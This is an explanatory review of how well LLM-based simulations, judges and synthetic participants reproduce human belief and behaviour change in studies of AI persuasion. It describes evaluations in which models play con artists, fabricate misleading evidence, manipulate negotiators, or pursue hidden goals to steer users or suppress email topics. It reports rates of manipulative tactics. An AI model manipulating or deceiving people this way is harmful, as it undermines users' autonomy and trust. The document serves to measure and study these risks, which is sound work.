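# Why simulated measures of belief change and behaviour change agree only partly with human outcomes

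## What the automated measures are and what agreement with people means

Automated measures of persuasion estimate how much a message or conversation would change what people believe or do, without asking those people. Researchers apply them mostly to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers and regulators want to know how strongly these models could influence users. The measuring is usually done by another LLM, which may play the recipient, predict how a real person's opinion changed, or grade the text. In each role it serves as a proxy, an automated substitute for a human outcome. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) describe agreement with human data as strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

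Suppose a model argues that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. A woman rates her agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, reads the model's messages, and then rates it at 55. A researcher shows the same messages to a synthetic participant, a language model told to answer as a human study participant would. Its rating starts at 40 and ends at 70. The model that argues is the persuader, whoever it addresses is the persuadee, and the change in the persuadee's rating is the belief shift, which is 15 points for the woman and 30 for the synthetic participant. The simulated shift is in the same direction as the woman's but twice as large. Agreement on direction is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the argument works, but measuring how strongly it works requires agreement on size too. A single pair of answers can't show whether the simulation is good enough for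 either purpose, because the woman might have answered 50 or 60 on another day.

The appeal of replacing human participants with automated measures is largely practical. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, needed 6,923 people to hold 18,978 conversations, and they paid the professional canvassers among their human persuaders £140 an hour. Dementaviciute and her co-authors could run nine automated methods on the same fifteen models, and each method used the same items for every model. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods from 27 papers, lists reproducibility as an advantage alongside speed and lower cost. Synthetic participants also do not tire of long questionnaires.

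Researchers also use simulation for ethical reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, hold that researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in an experiment, so their human participants chose between invented investment funds and invented food supplements. Simulation avoids this problem because nobody loses money when a model playing a con artist cheats a simulated participant. But this makes simulation most attractive for the harms on which researchers have the least human data to check it against.

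### How experiments measure change in people

The basic persuasion experiment measures people's views before and after a randomly assigned conversation. In the first of the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic instead.

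The control group matters because opinions can move between two ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. People think again, or guess what the experimenter hopes to see. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had a more specific worry: half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so merely talking to a chatbot might change someone's view of them. Its control participants talked to the chatbot about travel. Researchers then compute the treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between the people exposed to the persuader and the control group:

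treatment effect = mean final rating with persuasion − mean final rating without it

If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 55 and the control group at 43, the persuaded group's average belief shift is 15 points but the treatment effect is 12. A proxy that predicts 15 matches the belief shift but overestimates the treatment effect by 3 points. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary crowd workers had a treatment effect of 4.7 points, and the AI systems' effect was 8.2 points larger.

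The meaning of the result also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants flip cards with arguments for one side of the question. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation with a model beyond that of reading one-sided text, which may be much smaller than its effect relative to a chat about travel. Comparing a simulated effect with a human one requires simulating the control condition too, or at least knowing which control condition was used to calculate the human figure.

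Some experiments record a behavioural outcome, something the persuadee does, because people's actions can differ from their stated beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real UK petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers raise real money for the charity Save the Children.

All of these outcomes are imperfect measures. People who already agree have little room to move further. In that same work, the advantage of AI over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, and the researchers think that limited room may account for part of the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A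 proxy that exactly reproduced the immediate rating would therefore overstate the change remaining after a month by a factor of more than two.

Measuring actions in a laboratory has its own weaknesses. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could give up part of a bonus for a civic non-profit that did not exist, which they learned only at the end. They believed the choice was real, but the stakes were small. Researchers also can no longer be certain that survey answers come from humans, because some people who take online surveys let a language model write their answers. A researcher who validates a simulation against such data is partly comparing one model with another.

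### Three families of proxy

The most literal proxy is the synthetic participant, a model set up to stand in for one particular person. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recruited 391 people in the UK and showed them three Reddit comments on each of three topics, including universal basic income. For each person, they gave a model that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion, showed it the same comments, and asked for the final opinion. This lets researchers compare each model's answer with that person's own.

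Most automated tests have no human counterpart of this kind. Seven of the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted need a simulated persuadee, and they measure different things. After the first and last rounds of the conversation, one method has the persuadee fill in a questionnaire about its intention to eat less meat. Another counts the dollars the persuadee gives to a persuader playing a con artist. This "donation" is text that a program reads as a payment, so a synthetic participant's action is more like a statement than a person's action is. Researchers can also measure beliefs more often. The platform in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collects repeated belief reports during a conversation from both human and simulated persuadees, so researchers can compare how beliefs changed along the way as well as where they ended.

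A model can instead stay outside the conversation and predict its effect on a real person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, such as steering the user towards a commercial product. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers later gave four models the transcript, the belief statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. This method uses the person's own replies, including any hesitation or pushback, whereas a synthetic participant generates them. It saves less effort than using synthetic participants, because a person still has to hold the conversation.

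The prediction can be a plain yes or no. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used online discussions in which the original poster confirms whether a reply changed their view, and compared those confirmations with language models' verdicts.

An LLM judge scores a text or conversation without playing the persuadee or predicting any particular person's rating. In one method from the nine-way comparison, GPT-4o rates the effectiveness of each persuasion attempt from 1 to 5. In another, it decides which of two texts is better argued. Researchers also train small scoring models for a similar purpose, using human judgements of which text in a pair is more persuasive. Judges of this sort measure what readers think of an argument, but readers may admire an argument without changing their opinion.

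Researchers also use judges to count manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues had a judge look for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers told the model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. These figures measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Measuring efficacy, or how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, requires a persuadee.

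### Kinds of agreement

A claim that a proxy "matches human data" can mean several things. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, collected the ways researchers have supported such claims, which range from getting the sign of an effect right to reproducing the answers of named individuals. Agreement on direction is the weakest useful result. If nearly every persuasive message moves people at least slightly towards its conclusion, a proxy that always predicts a small positive shift will nearly always get the direction right without measuring anything.

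Magnitude agreement is how close the size of the simulated change comes to the size of the human change. Rank agreement is how far two measures put models, messages or conditions in the same order. The usual statistic for it is Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and about 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. The two kinds of agreement can separate completely. Take three models that shift people by 2, 4 and 6 points, and two imaginary proxies:

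| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Spearman's ρ with people | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Inflated proxy | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Reversed proxy | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 2.7 |

The inflated proxy ranks the models perfectly but predicts three times the actual average effect. The reversed proxy predicts the average exactly and has the smaller mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between prediction and outcome, ignoring its sign. But a developer who used the reversed proxy to choose the least persuasive model would pick C, the most persuasive one. If the developer instead added safeguards to any model that shifts people by more than 8 points, the inflated proxy would wrongly trigger them for all three models, while the reversed proxy would lead to the correct decision for each.

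The developer could correct the inflated proxy by subtracting 8 from every score, but couldn't detect the error from the scores of 10, 12 and 14 without a human sample. Hullman and colleagues describe similar inflation in large comparisons, where simulated effects correlate well with human effects but are too big. The perfect ranking in the table could also be due to chance, because a proxy that ordered three models at random would get them all right one time in six. Even with fifteen models, as in Dementaviciute and colleagues, a rank correlation whose true value is near zero has a standard error of about 0.27.

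A proxy can also match the human average while being wrong about individuals. If one person moves up 10 points and another down 10, a proxy that swaps the two gets the average exactly right but is 20 points wrong about each person. Pohl and colleagues compared six models on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GPT-5-Mini's simulated final opinions had the smallest average difference from the human ones, 0.01 of a step, but the second-largest mean absolute error, 0.82 of a step. For yes-or-no outcomes, Cohen's κ measures agreement on individual cases. It is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Chen and colleagues found values between 0.079 and 0.178 for agreement between their models and the original posters.

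A simulation can match the average human response and still get the spread of responses wrong. An average shift of 5 points can come from a hundred people who each move 5 points, or from ten who move 50 and ninety who don't move. The difference matters to anyone worried about a vulnerable minority, but neither the average effect nor a ranking of models by average effect shows it. The simulations by Pohl and colleagues got the spread wrong. People kept their opinion more often than the models did, and those who changed it tended to change it by more.

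### Reliability and the correction for noise

Even an ideal proxy would not correlate perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain noise. Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The standard theory treats each score as a true value plus a random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is noise, to 1, when none of it is.

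Random error widens the scatter of each measure and adds nothing to what the two have in common, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. If the errors in measure A and measure B are independent of each other and of the true values, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

and dividing gives the correction for noise:

true r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

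Suppose a proxy correlates with human belief shift at 0.40, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the proxy and 0.5 for the human measure. The highest correlation these measures could show, even if they tracked exactly the same thing, is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, or about 0.63. The observed 0.40 should therefore be judged against 0.63 rather than 1. Dividing 0.40 by this ceiling corrects for unreliability and gives a correlation of about 0.63. (The ceiling and the corrected value match here only because the observed correlation happens to equal the product of the reliabilities.) The corrected correlation is still below 1, so a real difference remains between what the proxy measures and what people do.

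Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting a test in two and correlating the halves. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this a hundred times for each of their nine methods, adjusting for each half being shorter than the full test. Reliability was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight of the methods and 0.74 for the other. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid, since the inflated proxy above could return the same scores of 10, 12 and 14 every time.

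The correction accounts only for random error, so it does not fix a proxy that is consistently too high. When the reliabilities are uncertain, the corrected correlation is uncertain too and can even exceed 1, so Dementaviciute and colleagues cap it at 1. The correction also does not improve the proxy itself. In the example, the noisy proxy still has a correlation of 0.40 with the noisy human ratings, and anyone who uses it to make a decision has to work with that correlation.

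Belief shift in individuals is especially noisy to measure because it is the difference between two ratings and carries the error of both. If two ratings have equal spread, a reliability of 0.9 each and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Some researchers therefore measure a simulation against people's own consistency. Hullman and colleagues describe a project by Park and co-workers that built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations reproduced those people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

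Averaging over many people removes much of the noise, so a proxy can look better at ranking models than at predicting individual people's outcomes. The reliability of a model's average effect is roughly M / (M + P / n), where M is the variance between models, P is the variance between people and n is the number of people per model. The human effects of 2, 4 and 6 points have a variance of 4. In Shen and colleagues' data, belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, a variance of 484. With 100 people per model, reliability would be 4 / (4 + 4.84), or about 0.45. With 1,000, it would be about 0.89.

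## How well the automated methods agree with people and with one another

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review that Dementaviciute also led, found strong agreement with human data for argument scoring and mixed agreement for changes in belief or behaviour. Researchers have compared only some of the 30 methods with human data, so these findings apply only to those. She and her co-authors presented the review in 2026 at *Trustworthy AI for Good*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They group the methods partly by form. In dialogue methods, a model talks to a persuadee, usually another model. In dataset methods, a model writes texts for a fixed list of items, and in debate methods, several models argue with one another. The score can come from an LLM judge, a small model trained on human judgements, the persuadee's own report, the correct answers of a dataset, or a fixed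 rule such as whether the persuadee paid.

Even for argument scoring, agreement with people depends on which model does the judging. In a method called Rationale, a model receives two arguments on the same side of a debate and writes a case for preferring one of them. An LLM judge then decides whether that case is more persuasive than one that GPT-4 wrote. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against 211 human verdicts and found that it agreed with 77% of them (Cohen's κ = 0.62). GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the study that introduced the method, reached a κ of only 0.46.

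GPT-4o and the human readers both judged which text was more persuasive. In Rewrite Text, a model rewrites a passage to make it more persuasive. A small model trained on people's answers to that same question scores the result, so some of its agreement with people comes from its training.

Human judgements of this kind are also easier to collect than belief shifts. The review team's online catalogue, the LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources* page, lists one dataset of 16,000 argument pairs labelled for which argument is more convincing, and another of 2,700 text pairs with three human annotators. Because individual belief shifts are so noisy, the human measure, rather than the models, may explain part of the difference between strong and mixed agreement.

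In 2024 the AI company Anthropic measured how far people's beliefs shifted after they read arguments by its Claude models. The forum post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* interprets that study as evidence that Anthropic could not use its models to find the most persuasive arguments, though it credits other researchers with some success at a similar task. If that interpretation is right, a scorer can agree well with readers' preferences between texts and still fail to identify the text that changes their beliefs most. But this is one person's interpretation of one study, and the models in it are now several generations old.

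Agreement can be much lower for changes in individual people's views. The models that Chen, Chen and Li tested did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a reply had changed the original poster's mind. A judge can assess much of an argument's quality from the text, but whether the argument changed someone's mind also depends on that person.

### Nine methods on the same fifteen models

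Researchers can check whether the automated methods agree with one another even when human outcomes are missing. Dementaviciute and colleagues took the methods in the review and dropped those that had no public code or whose code they could not readily run. They also dropped tournaments such as social-deduction games, because a model's score there depends on which other models play. They adapted the remaining nine methods to run on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol.

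GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one. In three of the original studies, the tested model also played the persuadee, so a high score could mean that it persuaded well or that it was easily persuaded. Using the same persuadee for every model removes that ambiguity.

The table gives each method's reliability from the split-half check, its rank correlation with the average ranking from the other eight methods, and its rank correlation with a measure of general capability. In the first five methods, the persuader can succeed by rational persuasion, while the last four require manipulation, such as deceiving the persuadee.

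| Method | What the tested model does | What produces the score | Reliability | ρ with other methods | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Makes the case for one of two arguments | LLM judge | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Rewrite Text | Makes a human text more persuasive | Trained scorer | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a social or political claim | Persuadee's ratings | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
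| Reduce Meat | Encourages a persuadee to eat less meat | Persuadee's questionnaire | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | LLM judge | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a false answer | Persuadee's answer | 0.98 | −0.37 | −0.57 |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist asking for money | Amount the persuadee gives | 0.97 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
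| MakeMeSay | Gets the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | Rule and LLM judge | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers | 0.74 | 0.39 | not calculated |

No two methods ranked the models in the same order. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight methods with reliability above 0.80, the mean Spearman's ρ between pairs was 0.25, and the highest for any pair was 0.73. The interval for the mean, which reflects uncertainty from the choice of models, runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different set of fifteen models might have shown moderate agreement or none.

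These eight methods are too reliable for random noise to be the main cause of their disagreement. Even the noisiest pair, Reduce Meat and Benign Request, could have correlated at up to 0.86. Correcting for noise as generously as the reliability estimates allow raises the mean correlation only to 0.29, far below the 0.7 that researchers commonly expect from two measures of the same thing.

Mislead Debate was the exception. It failed the reliability check partly because the researchers limited each message to 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When they generated the answers again without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but different models looked persuasive, and the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21.

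High reliability can also hide differences between persuadees. Reduce Meat uses two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. Its pooled score is reliable, but the models' rankings on the two personas were partly opposite (ρ = −0.30).

Much of the agreement between methods comes from the weakest models, which most methods rank near the bottom. The mean ρ was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, most of them fairly small, and 0.00 among the five larger models that they accessed through online services. A rank correlation over five models has a standard error of about 0.5, so the zero is only a rough estimate. But developers and regulators most need to compare these larger models, and the data show no sign that the methods agree about them.

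### Refusals scored as failures

Some models refuse to play a con artist or to argue for a falsehood. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. This score reflects what users would encounter, but it cannot distinguish a model that refuses to manipulate from one that is unable to. Five of the seven academic studies their methods draw on do not mention refusals.

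When the researchers recalculated the rankings without refused or empty attempts, the mean ρ over the eight reliable methods rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so refusals had lowered agreement by about a quarter. More than half of the rise came from removing Claude-Fable-5.1's score on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time.

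These figures leave out models that decline without saying so. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, but GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, the persuadee adopted the wrong answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If its corrections never misled the persuadee, its overall score would still be only about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that succeeded at the median rate but declined only 12% of the time, the lowest rate among the fifteen, would score about 55% because it tried more often.

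Across all fifteen models, the share of declined paragraphs had a correlation of −0.81 with the False Claim score. Scoring only the paragraphs that supported the false claim raised the method's average correlation with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38.

That second score has its own bias because models decline different paragraphs and are therefore scored on different sets. A cautious model may write only for the least objectionable claims. If those claims are also easier to believe, excluding declined attempts exaggerates the model's ability. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing a version from before the final safety training, which is more likely to attempt every item, but outside researchers usually have only the released version.

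All nine methods instruct the model to persuade, so even a score that separated ability from willingness would not show how often a model tries to persuade people without being asked. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite other work in which models often attempted persuasion on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with directly.

### Task type and general capability

The five rational persuasion methods agreed moderately with one another, with a mean ρ of 0.56. The three reliable manipulation methods hardly agreed with one another (0.03) or with the rational ones (0.06). Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational methods and in the bottom two on all three manipulation methods. A developer who tested it only on manipulation tasks would conclude that it was one of the least persuasive models in the set.

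By contrast, agreement between methods depended little on what they measured. Methods that measured the same kind of outcome (belief change, behaviour or argument quality) agreed slightly less on average (0.13) than methods that measured different kinds (0.30). This does not contradict the review, which distinguished argument scoring from belief or behaviour change by comparing methods with people. Two methods that score arguments could both match readers' judgements well and still rank models differently, because the models rewrite a news passage in one and write a debate speech in the other.

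The division by task type is suggestive at best. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping eight methods, so one was likely to look good by chance. Random grouping would produce a gap this large with probability 0.036 when task type is considered alone, but 0.39 after correcting for all eighteen groupings. The result also depends on how they classify Benign Request, where the goal is harmless but the model may use manipulative strategies to reach it.

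General capability explains part of the pattern. The researchers tested every model on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then averaged the two results into a capability score. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models correlated strongly with this score (ρ = 0.90). False Claim's ranking correlated negatively with it (ρ = −0.57), because more capable models declined its task more often.

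Two methods can therefore agree only because both reward capable models. To check for this, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which estimate how far two rankings a and b still agree after removing what capability C predicts in each:

partial ρ = (ρ_ab − ρ_aC × ρ_bC) / √((1 − ρ_aC²) × (1 − ρ_bC²))

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability were 0.90 and 0.63, so capability alone would predict a correlation of 0.57, the product of the two. Capability therefore accounts for all of their agreement, and the partial correlation is about zero. False Claim and Reduce Meat had a correlation of −0.11. False Claim's correlation with capability was −0.57, so capability alone would predict a correlation of −0.36 between these two. They agreed more than that, and controlling for capability raises their correlation to 0.39.

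Across all pairs of reliable methods, removing capability lowered the mean ρ from 0.25 to 0.15. Whether to remove it depends on what the score is for. Understanding an objection and answering it takes general ability, so a measure that excluded capability entirely would probably miss part of persuasion. But a developer learns little from a persuasion test that reproduces the results of a knowledge test. Human data offer some support for this second concern. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large experiment with single political messages in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after adjusting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic.

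### Manipulation across six environments

Published methods could differ because each research team writes its own prompts and scoring rules. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reduced that problem by testing six models in each of six environments built within one framework, across 13,590 scenarios. In one environment, a scripted buyer asks a model five factual questions about a product, and a program counts the misleading and false answers. In another, the model bargains over 100 tokens and can overstate how much it values them.

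The researchers ranked the models in each environment by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the ten pairs of the first five environments, the mean correlation between rankings (ρ) was 0.055, and four of the correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in the debate environment was the least manipulative in the sales environment.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but six models are few for so general a claim. With six models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 when the true value is zero, so even the strongest correlations they report, −0.60 and 0.55, could easily arise by chance. Averaging over ten pairs reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same six models appear in every pair.

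The environments also measure different things, and most measure propensity rather than efficacy. Only the debate score depends on whether a simulated audience changes its mind. In the committee environment, the score is the model's private bias towards a favoured candidate before discussion begins, when the model has not yet influenced anyone. A low correlation between these scores is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that manipulates people successfully in one setting would do so in another.

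The experiments do suggest why rankings might change. A model's instructions and incentives had the largest effect on manipulation when it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do. The difficulty of the case, such as whether the product was defective, mattered most when the model could gain by misrepresenting facts. Models also respond differently to these pressures. When the penalty for overstating a valuation was large enough that a model could never gain by lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Its rank would therefore depend on the size of the penalty the researchers chose.

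Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation on a sixth environment, in which a model sorts email under a hidden instruction to suppress a topic. They registered their predictions before running it, and instructions did matter more than difficulty, by a factor of about six. This makes the explanation more credible than the ranking result alone made it, though the evidence still comes from only six environments.

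### Whether disagreement rules out a match with people

Suppose there were a single true ranking of the fifteen models by how strongly they persuade people. Methods that disagree with one another could not all match it, and the size of their disagreement limits how well they could match it on average. If k methods have a mean correlation of m with one another, then

highest possible average correlation with any one ranking = √((1 + (k − 1) × m) / k)

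The limit exists because no ranking can correlate at more than 1 with the sum of the methods' standardised ranks. It still allows two methods with no correlation between them to each correlate at 0.71 with the human ranking, because each might capture a different part of it. The limit is about 0.59 for eight methods with a mean correlation of 0.25, and about 0.80 for the five rational persuasion methods alone.

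So the eight methods can't all be good substitutes for the same human ranking. One of them still could be, since the limit applies to the average, but the rankings don't show which. Rationale correlates most closely with the others, at 0.85, but a method can also do so because it shares the others' errors. Its judge has been checked directly against people, but only on readers' preferences between texts.

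The assumption of a single human ranking may be wrong. One model could be the most persuasive on a political question and another when asking people for money. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the results of human studies also seem to depend on the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. Each method could then be accurate for its own task, and the methods' disagreement would reflect real differences in how people respond.

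An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by testing the same models with people on two of the tasks. If the human rankings for the two tasks also correlated weakly, the disagreement between the automated methods would be less of a problem. If the human rankings were nearly the same, at least one method would have to be wrong. The experiment would be expensive because, if models differ as much as in the earlier reliability example, each task would need about 1,000 people per model, or 15,000 people to rank fifteen models.

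Better agreement between the methods would not prove that they reflect how people respond, because seven of the nine use GPT-4.1-mini as the persuadee. If it is persuaded by long, confident answers that people would find tiresome, all seven could wrongly favour the same models. The researchers repeated two of the methods with a small Claude model as the persuadee and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. The rankings therefore don't depend entirely on GPT-4.1-mini, but the two language models may share responses that people don't have. A weak persuadee could also hide real differences between strong persuaders if all of them persuade it equally.

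The comparison includes no new human data, and its conclusions apply to the methods as adapted, since the researchers did not rerun any original method in full. Some adaptations affect how easily the persuadee gives in. In Benign Request, the prompt tells GPT-4.1-mini to resist; without that instruction, it accepted almost every request.

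## Simulated people placed in the same persuasion experiments

In most experiments that exposed simulated and real people to the same persuasion, the simulated people changed their answers more. But one simulated person that followed a fixed program was much harder to persuade than real people were.

### The synthetic persuasion paradox

The widest gap appears in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), a study of environmental attitudes. The researchers recruited 1,200 American adults, of whom 1,129 gave usable answers. Each person either read a persuasive text about climate change and plastic or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot. The text or chatbot used one of four strategies: asking people to imagine their future selves, appealing to their morals, suggesting specific actions, or letting the model choose its own approach.

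The researchers then put two sets of synthetic participants through the same questionnaires and conversations. They gave the first set the traits of their human participants. For the second set, they wrote a program that invented 1,200 people by combining names, jobs, hobbies and attitudes to climate change. The table gives average changes, as a percentage of each scale's maximum, from the researchers' comparison of the text and chat conditions.

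| Outcome | People | Synthetic participants with real people's traits | Synthetic participants with invented traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The chatbot seemed to persuade models but had almost no effect on people, a pattern Doudkin and colleagues call the "synthetic persuasion paradox." The clearest error is in the last row, which concerns what people already do. A short conversation can't change that, and people's answers stayed the same, but the synthetic participants reported using much less plastic than they had reported a few minutes earlier. The researchers suspect the models gave the answers that would look best.

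Using real people's traits brought the simulation closer to the human result on the first three outcomes, though it still overstated the change by a factor of 3.5 to 16. The improvement may be due to different starting attitudes rather than demographic detail. The program spread the invented people evenly across pro-climate, neutral and anti-climate attitudes. Their intention to act started at 67% of the maximum, compared with 77% for the group based on real people, so they had more room to change.

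The study provides much weaker evidence on whether the strategies rank in the same order for people and the invented participants. For reported behaviour, the two groups' average changes under the four strategies had a correlation of −0.97, so the strategies that moved one group most moved the other least. But a correlation over four points is very uncertain, and this was one of several outcomes the researchers tested. The human averages were also so close to zero that their order is probably mostly noise.

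The researchers had chosen those strategies by comparing seven in 15,000 simulated interactions and keeping four that performed well. With people, only two effects passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04 and p = 0.034), which could easily happen by chance across so many tests. The researchers did not try the rejected strategies on people, so nobody knows whether the simulation had at least picked the best of a weak set, but it did not show that the whole set was weak. Conversations with AI can change people's views considerably, as the UK policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed, so a useful simulation would have to distinguish effective conversations from ineffective ones.

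### Real and simulated starting opinions

The synthetic participants in that study answered the opening questionnaire themselves, so errors in their starting opinions could have affected their later answers. Pohl and colleagues tested the two steps separately. Their 391 participants gave 1,173 pairs of opinions before and after reading comments on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The six models first simulated each final opinion using the person's real starting opinion.

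With that information, the models did fairly well on average. The mean difference between human and simulated final opinions ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 of a step on the five-step scale. Only Llama-3.3-70B's bias, at 0.12, remained significant after correction for testing six models. GPT-5.2's bias, at 0.07, would have been significant without the correction. The models differed more in their errors about individuals, with mean absolute errors ranging from 0.64 of a step for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

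The researchers then withheld the starting opinions and had the models generate them from the other details about each person. All six models produced too few strong opinions. When the models simulated final opinions from these generated starting opinions, all six showed a systematic bias (p < 0.0001 for each).

Part of the success with real starting opinions therefore came from the many people who kept their opinion after reading the comments, since a model given their starting opinion already had the right final answer. The design also made it hard to see whether a model shifted its answers too readily in response to every argument. Most people read comments that argued in different directions, so the resulting errors would partly cancel out. In the environmental study, every message pushed the same way, so the same tendency would have inflated the average.

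Averages across topics also hid errors on particular topics. The question about universal basic income used a statement in favour of the policy for half the participants and one against it for the other half. People's support for the policy fell by 0.43 of a step with the favourable wording and 0.36 with the unfavourable wording, which was not a significant difference. The wording did affect the simulations by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which had the smallest individual errors of the six models. Its simulated support fell by 0.54 with the favourable wording and 0.05 with the unfavourable wording.

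Adding personal details to the prompts did not reliably bring the models' results closer to people's. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality information from three models' prompts but kept the real starting opinions. GPT-5-Mini's average difference from people went from 0.011 to −0.005 of a step, and Qwen3-32B's went from 0.055 to 0.073. Almost none of those details predicted how much the human participants changed their minds, which makes this result less surprising.

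Personal details are also a poor substitute for asking people what they think. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve openly available models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment. The models rated statements about immigration and about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, as those people had done. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and the people's own was 0.31, for Llama 3.3 70B.

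The distribution of simulated ratings also differed from the human one. A typical measure of this difference is how far individual ratings would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match. That distance was between 0.28 and 1.40 points, depending on the model, compared with only 0.06 points between two random halves of the human sample. Models trained to reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements more than people did, while the other models tended to agree more.

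### Conformity and the choice of arguments

Proma and colleagues simulated an experiment on social influence rather than argument. People rated a statement, saw what others in a small network believed, could revise their rating, and then chose whom to follow in the next round. Each model went through the same stages and received the same peers' opinions as the person it was simulating. The researchers compared 1,023 rounds.

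The models changed their ratings more on average than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the matching individuals. The models also followed the group more closely. Among people, the gap between a participant's first rating and the peers' average had a correlation of about 0.32 with how far the participant then moved. This correlation was higher for eleven of the twelve models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for one.

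Random error in the first rating may also explain some of that difference. Both quantities subtract that rating, so error in it produces a positive correlation even if nobody pays attention to their peers. If someone who usually answers 2 happens to answer 1 the first time, their peers' ratings will be further above theirs, and their next answer will probably be higher anyway. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers more varied, which may have added to this error. The models also started from their own generated ratings, many of them wrong, so they faced different gaps from the people they represented.

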